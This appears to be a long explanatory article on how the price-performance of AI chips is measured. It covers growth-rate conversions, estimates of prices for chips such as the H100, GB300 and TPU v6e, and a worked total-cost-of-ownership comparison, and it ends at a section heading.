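# Measuring the price-performance of AI hardware: methods and pitfalls

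## What a price-performance figure measures

The price-performance of AI hardware is the amount of computing that a dollar buys. Analysts calculate it by dividing a measure of a chip's performance by a measure of its cost. They usually state its growth as a doubling time, the number of years it takes to double at a constant growth rate. Published estimates include doubling times as short as 1.5 years and as long as 4.4, and they differ mostly because analysts choose different prices, performance figures and chips.

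A buyer can learn little from a chip's price alone. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from a research institute that collects data on AI, gives launch prices of $5,700 for the P100 in 2016 and $34,000 for the H100 in 2022. Both were flagship chips from Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips. The H100 cost six times as much but performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar, so one H100 can do about as much computation as a hundred P100s.

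### Chips, operations and tokens

An accelerator is a chip built or adapted for the arithmetic of AI models. Examples include Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Training or running a model consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, or grids of numbers. Each entry in the result is a sum of products that the chip can compute without waiting for the other entries, so thousands of small arithmetic units can work at the same time. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the "tensor cores" that Nvidia added in 2017 to multiply matrices. Each core multiplied two four-by-four matrices and added a third, completing 64 multiply-and-add steps in a single tick of the chip's clock.

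A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and a multiply-and-add step counts as two. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second, and a teraFLOP/s is a trillion of them. Many writers use "FLOPS" for the rate and "FLOPs" for the count, which are easy to confuse. Data sheets give a chip's peak throughput, the highest rate it could reach with its arithmetic units fully busy, but chips run slower than this on real work.

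Peak throughput depends on precision, the number of bits used to store each number. FP32 uses 32 bits, FP16 uses 16, and the formats go down to FP4, which uses 4. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that halving the bits usually doubles the peak. A feature called structured sparsity can double it again. One chip therefore has several peak figures, and a FLOP/s figure is of little use without its format.

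People who use language models buy text, not operations. Models read and write text in tokens, which *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) defines as words, phrases or parts of words. Price-performance can therefore be measured in tokens per dollar. A large model needs more operations per token than a small one, so a figure in tokens per dollar describes the combination of a chip, a model and the software that connects them.

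### FLOP/s per dollar and FLOP per dollar

*To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a cost model for AI-generated content, puts the price of Nvidia's B200 at $40,000 and its peak FP16 performance, without sparsity, at 2,250 teraFLOP/s. Dividing performance by price gives about 56 billion FLOP/s per dollar. The inverse, price divided by performance, is about $18 per teraFLOP/s.

This is a rate per dollar of purchase price. It leaves open how much computing the dollar yields in the end, since that depends on how long the chip runs, how hard it works and what it costs to keep running:

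total FLOP per dollar = (peak FLOP/s × share of peak in use × seconds of service) ÷ (purchase price + running costs)

Suppose the B200 serves for four years, or 126 million seconds. (Epoch AI's overview gives a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it.) Suppose also, for illustration, that it averages 40% of its peak and that electricity, housing and other expenses come to $10,000 a year. The owner then gets about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar. If the owner retires the chip after two years, that figure drops to about 0.95 × 10¹⁸, although the chip's FLOP/s per dollar stays the same.

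An analyst who uses a rental price doesn't have to guess how long the hardware will last. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) starts from the lowest cloud price for an H100 in May 2023, $4.76 an hour, and assumes about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, a quarter of the chip's best case. Multiplying by 3,600 seconds and dividing by $4.76 gives roughly 8 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar. That price is long out of date, but the same calculation works with a current one.

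FLOP/s per dollar and total FLOP per dollar grow at the same rate only while service lives, utilization and the ratio of running costs to purchase price hold steady. In a 2022 study of 470 GPUs, Epoch AI compared its own trend in FLOP/s per dollar with the trend in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of AI training. It explained in a footnote that Cotra had measured the total computation a dollar buys, and it presented the comparison as only a rough one.

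### Converting between rates

If computing per dollar grows by a fraction *g* each year, then after *t* years a dollar buys (1 + *g*)ᵗ times as much. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for *t* gives:

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*)

Del Sozzo and colleagues find that FP16 performance per dollar grew 41% a year across Nvidia's data-center GPUs, a doubling time of 2.0 years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.41). *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*, an Epoch AI note (Rahman, 2024), implies a doubling time of 2.6 years.

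Economists often track the price of a unit of computing instead. If that price falls by a fraction *d* each year, a dollar buys 1 ÷ (1 − *d*) times as much, so:

*g* = 1 ÷ (1 − *d*) − 1

According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, Baily's team found that the price per teraFLOP/s fell by about 24% a year. One divided by 0.76 is 1.32, so computing per dollar rose by about 32% a year and doubled every 2.5 years. Anyone who mistook the 24% for a growth rate would get a doubling time of 3.2 years.

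The mistake is easy to make because both kinds of figure circulate with little labelling. Rahman's 30% is a yearly rise in performance per dollar. *To Store or To Regenerate?* also fits a 30% trend to Epoch AI's hardware data, but that is a yearly fall in dollars per teraFLOP/s, which is equivalent to a 43% rise in performance per dollar. After five years, a dollar buys 3.7 times as much computing at Rahman's rate and 5.9 times as much at the other.

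| Yearly rise in computing per dollar | Yearly fall in price per unit | Doubling time (years) | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23% | 2.6 | 3.7× |
| 32% | 24% | 2.5 | 3.9× |
| 41% | 29% | 2.0 | 5.6× |
| 43% | 30% | 1.9 | 5.9× |
| 49% | 33% | 1.7 | 7.3× |

Two more notations turn up. Analysts who fit a straight line to the logarithm of price-performance get a slope β, from which growth is e^β − 1 and the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ β. A slope of 0.344 therefore means 41% growth, not 34%. Others count orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives the same trend as 1.49× a year, as a doubling every 1.7 years and as 0.17 orders of magnitude a year. (The "1.49×" is growth of 49%, not 149%.)

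### The choices behind a figure

A single chip can have several prices. Epoch AI's overview lists the H100 at $34,000 on release. For its study of chip sales since 2023, Epoch AI estimated that buyers paid $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. Those prices cover only the card or module. For another comparison, Epoch AI divided the cost of an eight-GPU Nvidia server by eight. Total cost of ownership also includes networking, storage, cooling, power delivery, the building and the land, added up over the chip's life. The sales study found that price-performance grew 45% a year in nominal dollars and 49% after adjusting for inflation, because the adjustment raises the prices of older chips.

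The choice of performance figure can matter as much. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) uses peak FP32. For Nvidia's data-center GPUs, Del Sozzo and colleagues get annual growth of 31% with FP32 and 41% with FP16. Epoch AI's sales study uses total processing performance (TPP), which is peak operations per second multiplied by the bit width of the format. A chip that does 1,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 2,000 trillion at 8 bits scores 16,000 either way, so doubling speed by halving precision doesn't raise its score.

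These are all peak figures, which ignore memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page includes both in an index of inference (running finished models). By that index, capacity for agentic work grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while plain computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6. Neither number is per dollar, but the chips cost the same under either measure, so growth per dollar would differ by the same ratio.

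The figure also depends on which GPUs are in the sample. In its 2022 study, Epoch AI found that price-performance doubled every 2.46 years for all 470 GPUs, every 2.07 years for the 26 that were common in machine learning, and every 2.95 years for those with the most FLOP/s per dollar in a given month. The difference between 2.46 and 2.07 is within statistical error, and Epoch AI suspected that part of it came from laboratories spending more on top GPUs rather than from faster progress in the hardware.

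A price-performance figure depends on how much weight each chip gets. Del Sozzo and colleagues weight every GPU model equally. Epoch AI's sales study divides the total TPP sold in a quarter by the total dollars spent, so a chip counts in proportion to spending on it. In the last quarter of 2024, Google's TPU v6e offered more than six times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's H100 line, partly because Epoch AI priced it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners. But the TPU v6e accounted for only about 2% of spending, so it barely moved the average. The measured growth rate also depends on the period chosen. The spending-weighted figure grew just 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

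### Who is asking

None of these choices is right in general. A buyer choosing hardware wants to know how well the chips now on sale will run a particular workload, at the seller's quoted price plus running costs. Launch prices and ten-year trends are irrelevant to that decision, and peak performance is mostly irrelevant too. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes an open benchmark that addresses this need by measuring how accelerators perform when they serve models with current software, and it lists capacity planners among the benchmark's users.

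A forecaster of AI training compute has to convert future dollars into future operations. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, define hardware price-performance as this conversion. The forecaster therefore needs total FLOP per dollar, and its trend for the chips that AI developers actually buy. Over five years, growth of 30% a year multiplies the computing that a fixed budget buys by 3.7, while growth of 49% multiplies it by 7.3, about twice as much. *Trends in AI* reports that frontier training compute is growing fivefold a year, which would be a factor of about 3,000 over the same period, and that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year. Most of the growth in compute comes from spending, so an error in the price-performance trend has only a modest effect on the forecast.

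A statistician needs to deflate spending on AI hardware, which means converting it into a quantity of hardware. Suppose spending rises 50% in a year. If the price of a unit of computing fell 24%, the quantity rose 97%, but if the statistician deflates with a consumer price index that rose 3%, the quantity appears to have risen only 46%. The statistician therefore needs a price index that holds the quality of computing constant and covers everything that firms bought. Our World in Data explains that no comprehensive index exists for AI goods and services, and that it settled on US consumer prices after some debate. Spending adjusted this way reflects what else the money could have bought rather than the volume of AI equipment.

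Regulators can sometimes set rules without price data. US export controls on AI chips, for example, use technical thresholds, such as a TPP of 4,800. Officials need prices when they want to know what a foreign budget can buy. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that US approval of exports of Nvidia's H200, in place of the weaker H20, gave foreign buyers about twice as much TPP for the same money, though Epoch AI warns that prices in restricted markets are especially uncertain.

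Officials also need to know how quickly a given capability becomes available to more actors, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Better chips explain only part of this. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a 200-fold drop. If hardware price-performance doubles every two years, it accounts for a factor of four, and better algorithms and other savings account for the remaining factor of about fifty. The cost of using models has also fallen quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of five to ten a year for frontier models. A regulator who watched only FLOP/s per dollar would greatly underestimate how quickly capabilities spread.

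### From the H100 to the GB300

Two Nvidia products are a convenient test of this: the H100, from 2022, and the GB300, from the Blackwell Ultra generation of 2025. The GB300 combines a general-purpose processor and GPUs in one module, so a fair comparison is between one of its GPUs and one H100. Buyers switched quickly from the older product to the newer one. Epoch AI estimates that, in 2025 dollars, they spent $23 billion on the H100 and its close relative the H200 in the third quarter of 2024, before the GB300 went on sale. In the last quarter of 2025, by the same estimates, they spent $0.6 billion on the H100 and H200 and $32 billion on the GB300.

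How much more computing a dollar buys on a GB300 than on an H100 depends on how price and performance are measured. The ratio changes if the H100's 2025 price is used instead of its launch price, if the cost includes a server and its electricity, if the arithmetic uses 4 bits instead of 16, or if output is measured in tokens delivered to a user at a set speed.

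## Estimating the price of chips that have no list price

Nvidia publishes data sheets for the H100 and the GB300 but no price for either, so anyone who compares them has to estimate what they cost. Del Sozzo and colleagues ran into this problem when they collected release prices for Nvidia's data-center GPUs. The buyers are mostly companies and authorized distributors, who often negotiate bulk deals that may include custom features. Nvidia typically announces no retail price for its top models, so a "release price" for one of them is usually an estimate.

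Many accelerators are sold inside larger machines. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents the estimates behind its chip sales data, suggests that Nvidia's last flagship AI product with a suggested retail price may have been an eight-GPU A100 server, at $199,000 in 2020. Nvidia now sells most of its Blackwell GPUs in the NVL72, a rack that joins 72 GPUs and 36 Grace processors. Google and Amazon order chips for their own data centers and rent out the computing power. Google began selling TPUs to outsiders only recently.

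### Where price estimates come from

The most direct evidence is a report of what somebody paid. In March 2024, CNBC wrote that analysts put the H100 at $25,000 to $40,000, without saying whether that covered the GPU alone or its share of a server's price. In September 2024, the Financial Times quoted the research firm SemiAnalysis as saying that Nvidia was selling H100s for $20,000 to $23,000 after a recent cut. Both reports may have been right, since they differ in date and perhaps also in buyer and product. A reported price is hard to use without all three details.

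Executives sometimes give sales totals that can be used to calculate an average price. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200) outside China for $100 billion, an average of $25,000. If he rounded to the nearest million GPUs and the nearest $10 billion, the average could be anywhere from $21,000 to $30,000. Epoch AI calculated Hopper revenue of about $126 billion from Nvidia's accounts, which suggests an average nearer $30,000. Huang also cited 6 million Blackwell GPUs, but he counted the two pieces of silicon in each GPU separately, so dividing revenue by 6 million would give half the true price.

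Dividing the value of orders by the number of units gives a good estimate of the price if both figures cover the same products. Reuters reported analysts' estimates that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024 for over $12 billion, or roughly $12,000 each. The calculation is harder for the Chinese designer Cambricon, which took in 1.17 billion yuan from data-center chips in 2024 and sold about 38,900 units in total. Those figures suggest a price of 30,000 yuan, but Epoch AI estimates that 13,900 of the units were small embedded chips that brought in almost no revenue. Excluding them raises the estimate for Cambricon's main chip, the Siyuan 590, to about 46,600 yuan ($6,400). The same calculation for 2025 gives 58,800 yuan ($8,500) for the same chip. Cambricon had more customers by then, and Epoch AI suspects that its dominant buyer in 2024 had negotiated a steep discount.

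Reseller quotes are easy to find but usually higher than what a large buyer would pay. Street prices for the H800, an H100 variant for China, ranged from $35,000 to $69,000, while Reuters reported whole servers at about $35,000 per GPU. Quotes can also fail to reflect price changes. In a small set of public listings that Epoch AI collected, H100 servers cost around $35,000 per GPU with no clear change over time, although negotiated prices were reportedly falling.

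When no sale price is available, an analyst can add up the cost of the parts (the bill of materials) and apply the vendor's gross margin, which is the share of the price left after production costs:

price = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

Epoch AI estimated the production cost of Nvidia's B200. The GPU has two large dies, or pieces of silicon, cut from wafers that cost about $17,000 each, and Epoch AI assumed that 40% to 70% of the dies work. It also has 192 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at about $15 per gigabyte, or $2,880. Epoch AI assumed that 65% to 95% of assembled packages pass testing. When a package fails, its dies and memory are lost too, so the memory cost per working GPU is about $3,000 to $4,400. With packaging and other parts, the total is about $6,400, with a range of $5,700 to $7,300.

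At a gross margin of 75% to 80%, a GPU that costs $6,400 to make would sell for $25,600 to $32,000. Applying those margins to the full cost range widens the estimate to between $22,800 and $36,500. At a 75% margin, the price is four times the cost, so the $1,400 of uncertainty about memory adds $5,600 of uncertainty to the price. A change of one percentage point in the margin changes the price by about 4%. Treating the margin as a markup, by adding 75% to the cost, would wrongly give a price of $11,200. Nvidia's company-wide margin is about 75%, but its margin on AI GPUs may be higher. It sells most of them in trays and boards, on which its margin is probably lower than on the chip alone.

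Investment banks disagree about parts costs too. Zafar reports in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* that Bernstein's estimate for a rack of Nvidia's next-generation chips was well above Morgan Stanley's $7.8 million. Bernstein expected memory prices to jump.

### How Epoch AI sets its prices

Epoch AI uses all of this evidence. When it has only a price range, it takes the geometric mean, which is the square root of the low price times the high price. For a range of $22,000 to $30,000, that is about $25,700. The geometric mean treats an overestimate by some factor as being as bad as an underestimate by the same factor, which makes sense for a price that will be used in a ratio.

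| Chip | Range | Central estimate | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100/H200, 2023 | $27,000–35,000 | $30,000 | Sale |
| H100/H200, 2024 | $25,000–32,000 | $28,000 | Sale |
| H100/H200, 2025 | $22,000–30,000 | $26,000 | Sale |
| H20, 2024 | $10,000–15,000 | $12,000 | Sale |
| GB200, per GPU | $33,000–42,000 | $37,000 | Sale |
| GB300, per GPU | $38,000–49,000 | $43,000 | Sale |
| TPU v6e | $3,400–5,000 | $4,100 | Procurement |
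| TPU v7 | $9,800–14,700 | $12,000 | Procurement |
| Trainium2 | None given | $4,000 | Procurement |

In its study of chip sales, Epoch AI gives every chip except the H100 a single price for all quarters. Some of its price estimates are less certain than they appear. For the GB200, the evidence suggested $35,000 to $40,000, and Epoch AI widened the range in a way it calls "somewhat unprincipled." It then added 10% to 20% to get the GB300's range, so any error in the GB200's price also affects the GB300's. The H100's price also covers the H200, which has more memory and might sell for about $4,000 more if Nvidia applied its usual margin to the extra memory. Epoch AI uses the H100's performance for both, which probably makes the H100 itself look slightly too expensive.

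The estimates also change. In a dataset from January 2026, Epoch AI priced every H100 at $25,000 regardless of year. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a bug that applied higher Nvidia prices to 2024 and 2025 than intended, which lowered the estimated number of chips. Epoch AI calculates that number by dividing revenue by price, so a price that is 10% too high makes both the number of chips and the computing per dollar 9% too low.

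### Market price against procurement cost

Epoch AI prices Google's TPU v6e at $4,100 and Nvidia's H100 at $26,000. The TPU price is what Google pays Broadcom, which handles the chip's physical design and has it manufactured, while the H100 price is what Nvidia charges its customers. The TPU has 93% of the H100's total processing performance (TPP), so at these prices it provides 5.9 times as much TPP per dollar.

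The price Google pays for a TPU includes a margin for Broadcom. Epoch AI puts that margin at around 60%, with a plausible range of 50% to 65%, based mostly on hints from Broadcom's management. The price excludes the markup Google would add if it sold the chip, as well as Google's own spending on design and software. Nvidia has to recover its design and software costs from its customers. Epoch AI acknowledges that using this kind of price favors TPUs and Trainium.

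The higher the margin Google would charge, the more a comparison based on manufacturing cost overstates the TPU's advantage. The table shows that advantage under different assumptions, using a manufacturing cost of $1,750, the middle of Epoch AI's range.

| Assumed price of a TPU v6e | Price | TPP per dollar relative to an H100 |
|---|---|---|
| What Google pays Broadcom | $4,100 | 5.9× |
| Manufacturing cost plus a single 75% gross margin | $7,000 | 3.4× |
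| Google's cost plus a 50% gross margin | $8,200 | 2.9× |
| Google's cost plus a 75% gross margin | $16,400 | 1.5× |

The TPU would lose its advantage only if it sold for about $24,000, nearly six times what Google pays. Any plausible margin would therefore leave it some advantage on paper, but a ratio of 5.9 is far too high for an outside buyer. A 75% margin would nearly eliminate the advantage of Amazon's Trainium2, cutting its TPP per dollar from 4.4 times the H100's, based on Epoch AI's figures, to 1.1 times.

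Another test is to compare the chips at manufacturing cost, which removes the margins from both sides. At Epoch AI's prices, the TPU v6e has 3.3 times the TPP per dollar of Nvidia's GB200. The GB200's GPU has about 2.5 times the H100's TPP and costs about $6,400 to make. When both chips are valued at manufacturing cost, the TPU's advantage falls to about 1.4 times. Most of the gap between these two chips therefore comes from the difference in margins.

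Procurement cost is still the right price for some purposes. A forecaster estimating how much computing Google can add with a given budget should use what Google pays. But a cloud customer can't buy at that price. And if an industry average mixes procurement costs with Nvidia's selling prices, it will improve when companies shift spending from Nvidia's chips to their own, even if no chip gets cheaper to make, because the cost of their own chips doesn't include Nvidia's margin.

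### Chip, server or rack

A price "per GPU" can cover the GPU module alone or include a share of the cost of the server or rack. In May 2023 SemiAnalysis estimated that the eight GPUs in an H100 server cost $195,000, or about $24,000 each, while the whole server cost about $34,000 per GPU.

The difference is larger for the GB300. Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026), an article from an investor's newsletter, draws on recent purchase orders for GB300 racks at just under $5.0 million each. These were small orders, and the newsletter adjusted the figures slightly to protect the buyer's identity. Its breakdown allows an approximate split:

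| Part of the rack | Cost | Per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 72 GPU modules | $3.40 million | $47,000 |
| Grace processors, network cards and tray hardware | $0.95 million | $13,000 |
| Switches that connect the GPUs | $0.25 million | $3,500 |
| Power, cooling, frame, cabling and assembly | $0.40 million | $5,500 |
| Whole rack | $5.00 million | $69,000 |

If the rack price is divided by 72 and compared with a $26,000 H100, the GB300 appears to cost 2.7 times as much. Comparing only the modules gives a ratio of 1.8. The $22,000 difference between the two GB300 prices covers processors and connections that an H100 also needs, so it should be included only if the H100's price includes its share of a server.

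Rack prices vary by more than a factor of two. HSBC estimates that a GB300 rack costs $3 million, and Apple reportedly paid $3.7 million to $4 million. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million* gives a Morgan Stanley estimate of about $4 million for the largest cloud companies. Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* cites an unnamed source for a price of $6 million to $6.5 million and notes that Nvidia has never confirmed a list price. The $6 million to $6.5 million figure looks too high, and Data Gravity's purchase orders are better evidence. Configurations and warranties also differ, and many quotes leave out a proper warranty.

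### Launch prices, later prices and missing prices

Epoch AI's database of AI hardware lists release prices taken from news coverage and price archives. Launch prices suit a study of how technology improves between generations, but a chip can get cheaper afterwards. In Epoch AI's sales study, the H100's performance per dollar, adjusted for inflation, rose by 25% between early 2023 and late 2025 because its price fell. The study holds the prices of all other chips fixed, so it would miss a similar fall for any of them.

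Chips with no known price cause a different error. Del Sozzo and colleagues found prices for only 68 of their 102 GPUs and left the other third out of their per-dollar analysis. Prices were missing more often for GPUs with HBM, the type of memory found in the chips that matter most for AI. The researchers had prices for 27 of the 47 GPUs with HBM, compared with 41 of the 55 that use GDDR, a cheaper graphics memory. The need for a price also affected their list of the best GPU of each year. For 2023, they used one version of the H100 when they needed a price and another when they didn't.

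The published results allow a partial check on whether leaving out unpriced GPUs biased the trends. Among GPUs with prices, FP16 performance per dollar grew 40.8% a year and prices grew 14.8%, so performance must have grown about 61.6% (1.408 × 1.148 = 1.616). Among all 102 GPUs, it grew 62.3%. Dropping the unpriced GPUs therefore made almost no difference to the performance trend, but it could still have distorted the price trend, which can't be checked without the missing prices. An analyst should at least report how many chips are missing and of what type. Weighting by sales also helps if the missing chips sold poorly. For example, Epoch AI had no price for Amazon's older chips, but they made up less than half a percent of the computing power it tracked.

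### The price of a GB300 relative to an H100

Epoch AI's sales study gives the GB300 2.33 times the H100's TPP per dollar. The GB300 has about 3.8 times the TPP, so its price must be about 1.6 times as high (3.8 ÷ 2.33), or roughly $42,000 compared with $26,000 for the H100.

Other evidence gives ratios above and below that one, from about 1.4 to 2.0. In the data of Del Sozzo and colleagues, the B300, a close relative of the GB300's GPU, has 3.54 times the H200's TPP and 2.57 times its TPP per dollar, so it costs about 1.4 times as much. They had to approximate the B300's price from that of a multi-GPU system. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*, gives Morgan Stanley's breakdown of a GB300 rack, in which the GPUs cost about $2.5 million, or $35,000 each. The bank lists memory separately, at $374,000 for the rack, so a GPU with its memory could cost up to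 $40,000. Dividing these GPU prices by the $20,000 to $23,000 that SemiAnalysis reported for the H100 in 2024 gives a ratio of 1.5 to 2.0.

An H100 price of $26,000 also seems too high for 2025, at least for a large buyer. SemiAnalysis put the price of an eight-GPU H100 server at about $190,000, which is less than $24,000 per GPU, including the rest of the server. A lower H100 price would raise the ratio.

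| Basis of comparison | H100 | GB300, per GPU | Price ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU, H100 at its launch price | $34,000 | $42,000 | 1.2 |
| GPU, Epoch AI's 2025 prices | $26,000 | $42,000 | 1.6 |
| GPU, large buyers | $20,000–23,000 | $35,000–40,000 | 1.5–2.0 |
| Share of server or rack, small orders | $35,000 | $69,000 | 2.0 |
| Share of server or rack, large buyers | $24,000 | $42,000–56,000 | 1.8–2.3 |

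At recent prices, a reasonable estimate is that a GB300 GPU alone costs 1.4 to 2.0 times as much as an H100, and the ratio for large buyers is probably in the upper half of that range. A dollar then buys 1.9 to 2.7 times as much TPP on a GB300 as on an H100. If the price includes a share of the server or rack, the price ratio is closer to 2. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* supports this, with hourly ownership costs of $2.31 for the GB300 and $1.17 for the H100.

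## Working out total cost of ownership

SemiAnalysis calculates hourly costs for the two chips with a model of total cost of ownership (TCO), which divides an owner's lifetime costs by hours of use. Public figures are enough to build a rougher version and see which inputs affect the result most.

### What the owner pays for

An accelerator sits in a host server with general-purpose processors, memory and network cards. The owner also has to buy storage and the switches, optical links and cables that connect servers. In August 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that these extras raised the cost of an H100 server from $190,000 to $250,000 for a typical hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud companies). For a rack of GB200s, the extras raised the cost from $3.1 million to $3.9 million.

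The building and its power and cooling equipment are the other large capital cost. CRA's *The economics behind data center growth* (2025), a consultancy's note, puts the capital cost of a large data center at about $12 million per megawatt. Operators who don't build can rent space by the kilowatt, which is called colocation. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026), a study of how clouds bill for AI reasoning, uses a rent of $150 per kilowatt per month, excluding electricity. Building costs about the same. In its model of the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt data center, Epoch AI charges 13% of the building's cost each year, which at $12 million per megawatt is $130 per kilowatt per month.

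Running costs include electricity, staff and repairs. Cooling and electrical losses add to the power bill. Epoch AI assumes a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.14, which means the whole site draws 14% more power than its computing equipment.

### The formula

Buying hardware ties up money that the owner has borrowed or could have invested elsewhere. The yearly capital charge is the level payment that would repay the capital cost *C*, with interest at a cost of capital *r*, over a life of *n* years:

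yearly capital charge = *C* × *r*(1 + *r*)ⁿ ÷ ((1 + *r*)ⁿ − 1)

TCO per used GPU-hour = (yearly capital charge + yearly running costs) ÷ (8,760 × share of hours used)

At 8% over five years, the annual charge is 25% of the purchase price, so the five payments add up to 125% of it. If *r* is zero, the charge is *C* ÷ *n*, which accountants call straight-line depreciation. The formula assumes that the hardware is worthless after *n* years. An owner who expects to sell it then for an amount *S* first subtracts *S* ÷ (1 + *r*)ⁿ from *C*.

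A chip isn't busy for all 8,760 hours in a year. *A Unified Metric Architecture for AI Infrastructure* (2025), a catalogue of data-center metrics, therefore divides total cost by the GPU-hours delivered to workloads, which gives a figure that can be compared with cloud prices. The share of hours used differs from model FLOP utilization (MFU), which measures how much of a chip's peak performance a training run achieves while the chip is busy.

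*Who Pays for Thinking?* provides a check on the formula. It starts with a $285,000 eight-GPU server and adds 18% for network and storage. It assumes a five-year life, a 9.33% cost of capital, yearly operating costs of 3.5% of capital, and rent on 10.2 kilowatts plus a 10% allowance. At 70% use, the formula gives $2.43 per GPU-hour before electricity, compared with the study's own figure of $2.40.

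### An H100 and a GB300

For a large buyer, the capital cost of an H100 is one-eighth of SemiAnalysis' $250,000, or $31,250. No equally complete figure is available for the GB300, but two sources allow a rough estimate. Morgan Stanley estimates $4 million per rack for the largest cloud companies, and SemiAnalysis allows $0.8 million for the network and storage of a GB200 rack. The total is $4.8 million, or about $66,700 for each of the rack's 72 GPUs. The GB300's faster network may cost more than the GB200's.

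SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* lists power per chip as 1.37 kilowatts, and its *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* lists 2.12 kilowatts. Both figures include the host processor, network cards and a share of the cooling. In the example, the electricity cost is based on these figures and Epoch AI's price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. Rent is based only on the power used by the computing equipment, which is 1.20 and 1.86 kilowatts after dividing by the PUE.

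Estimates of the cost of capital differ less than they seem to, because some include inflation and others don't. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study of where data centers are most profitable, uses about 6% after inflation for big technology companies, which would be 8.7% in nominal terms with inflation at 2.5%. The example uses 8%, a five-year life and 80% utilization, with 3.5% of capital a year for staff and repairs.

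| Per GPU | H100 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital cost | $31,250 | $66,700 |
| Yearly capital charge | $7,830 | $16,700 |
| Colocation rent | $2,160 | $3,350 |
| Electricity | $1,000 | $1,550 |
| Staff and repairs | $1,090 | $2,330 |
| Total per year | $12,080 | $23,930 |
| Per hour owned | $1.38 | $2.73 |
| Per hour used | $1.72 | $3.41 |

The GB300's TCO is 1.98 times the H100's, but it has 3.8 times the TPP, so a dollar of TCO buys 1.9 times as much TPP. Both chips' costs per hour owned are 18% above SemiAnalysis' rates, but the ratio between them is almost identical (SemiAnalysis' is 1.97).

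The ratio has changed over time. SemiAnalysis put the GB200's TCO at 1.6 times the H100's in August 2025, and the GB300's at about 1.7 times in May 2026. One likely reason for the increase is that the H100 has become cheaper to own. SemiAnalysis put its cost at $1.42 an hour in August 2025, compared with $1.17 now.

The cost also depends on the owner. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of an H100 at $1.55 an hour for a neocloud (a company that mainly rents out GPUs), a third more than for a hyperscaler. Patel and Nishball (2024) note in *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* that neoclouds pay more for capital.

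### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one input at a time for the GB300, starting from $3.41 per used hour. The ranges come mostly from published estimates.

| Input | Range, cheapest case first | Cost per used hour | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of hours used | 90% to 60% | $3.03–4.55 | $1.52 |
| Rack price | $3 million to $5 million | $2.85–3.98 | $1.13 |
| Life | 6 years to 4 years | $3.09–3.90 | $0.81 |
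| Electricity, per kWh | 5 cents to 15 cents | $3.33–3.59 | $0.26 |
| Cost of capital | 6% to 10% | $3.29–3.54 | $0.25 |
| Rent, per kW-month | $130 to $196 | $3.35–3.56 | $0.21 |

The order of these factors depends partly on the ranges tested. Electricity and the cost of capital have about the same effect here, but only because the price of electricity triples across its range. Hours used and service life have much larger effects than either under any reasonable ranges. Data Gravity reaches a similar conclusion from its GB300 purchase orders, and ranks hours used above service life.

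The useful life of a chip is hard to estimate because companies' accounts are a poor guide to it. According to Data Gravity, Microsoft, Google and Oracle depreciate AI servers over four to six years, and the neocloud CoreWeave over six. A chip may well keep running for six years, but each new generation lowers what an hour on it is worth. The formula values an hour in year six the same as an hour in year one, so an analyst should choose a life somewhat shorter than the physical one. In Epoch AI's one-gigawatt model, which uses GB200s, shortening the equipment's life from seven years to three raises the yearly cost from about $7 billion to about $13 billion.

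These assumptions have little effect on a comparison between two chips if they are the same for both. Across the table's ranges for life, electricity, use and cost of capital, the GB300 remains 1.95 to 2.0 times as expensive as the H100. The ratio can change much more when the assumptions differ between the chips. An H100 bought now is an old design and may lose its value sooner. If it lasts four years and the GB300 lasts six, the cost ratio falls to 1.6, and a dollar buys 2.4 times as much TPP on the GB300. New systems can also be less reliable. SemiAnalysis reported in August 2025 that nobody had yet completed a large training run on GB200 racks, which still had hardware and software problems. If similar problems kept a GB300 busy for only 60% of hours while an H100 managed 80%, the cost ratio would be 2.6, and a dollar would buy only 1.4 times as much TPP on the GB300.

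### Hours lost to failures

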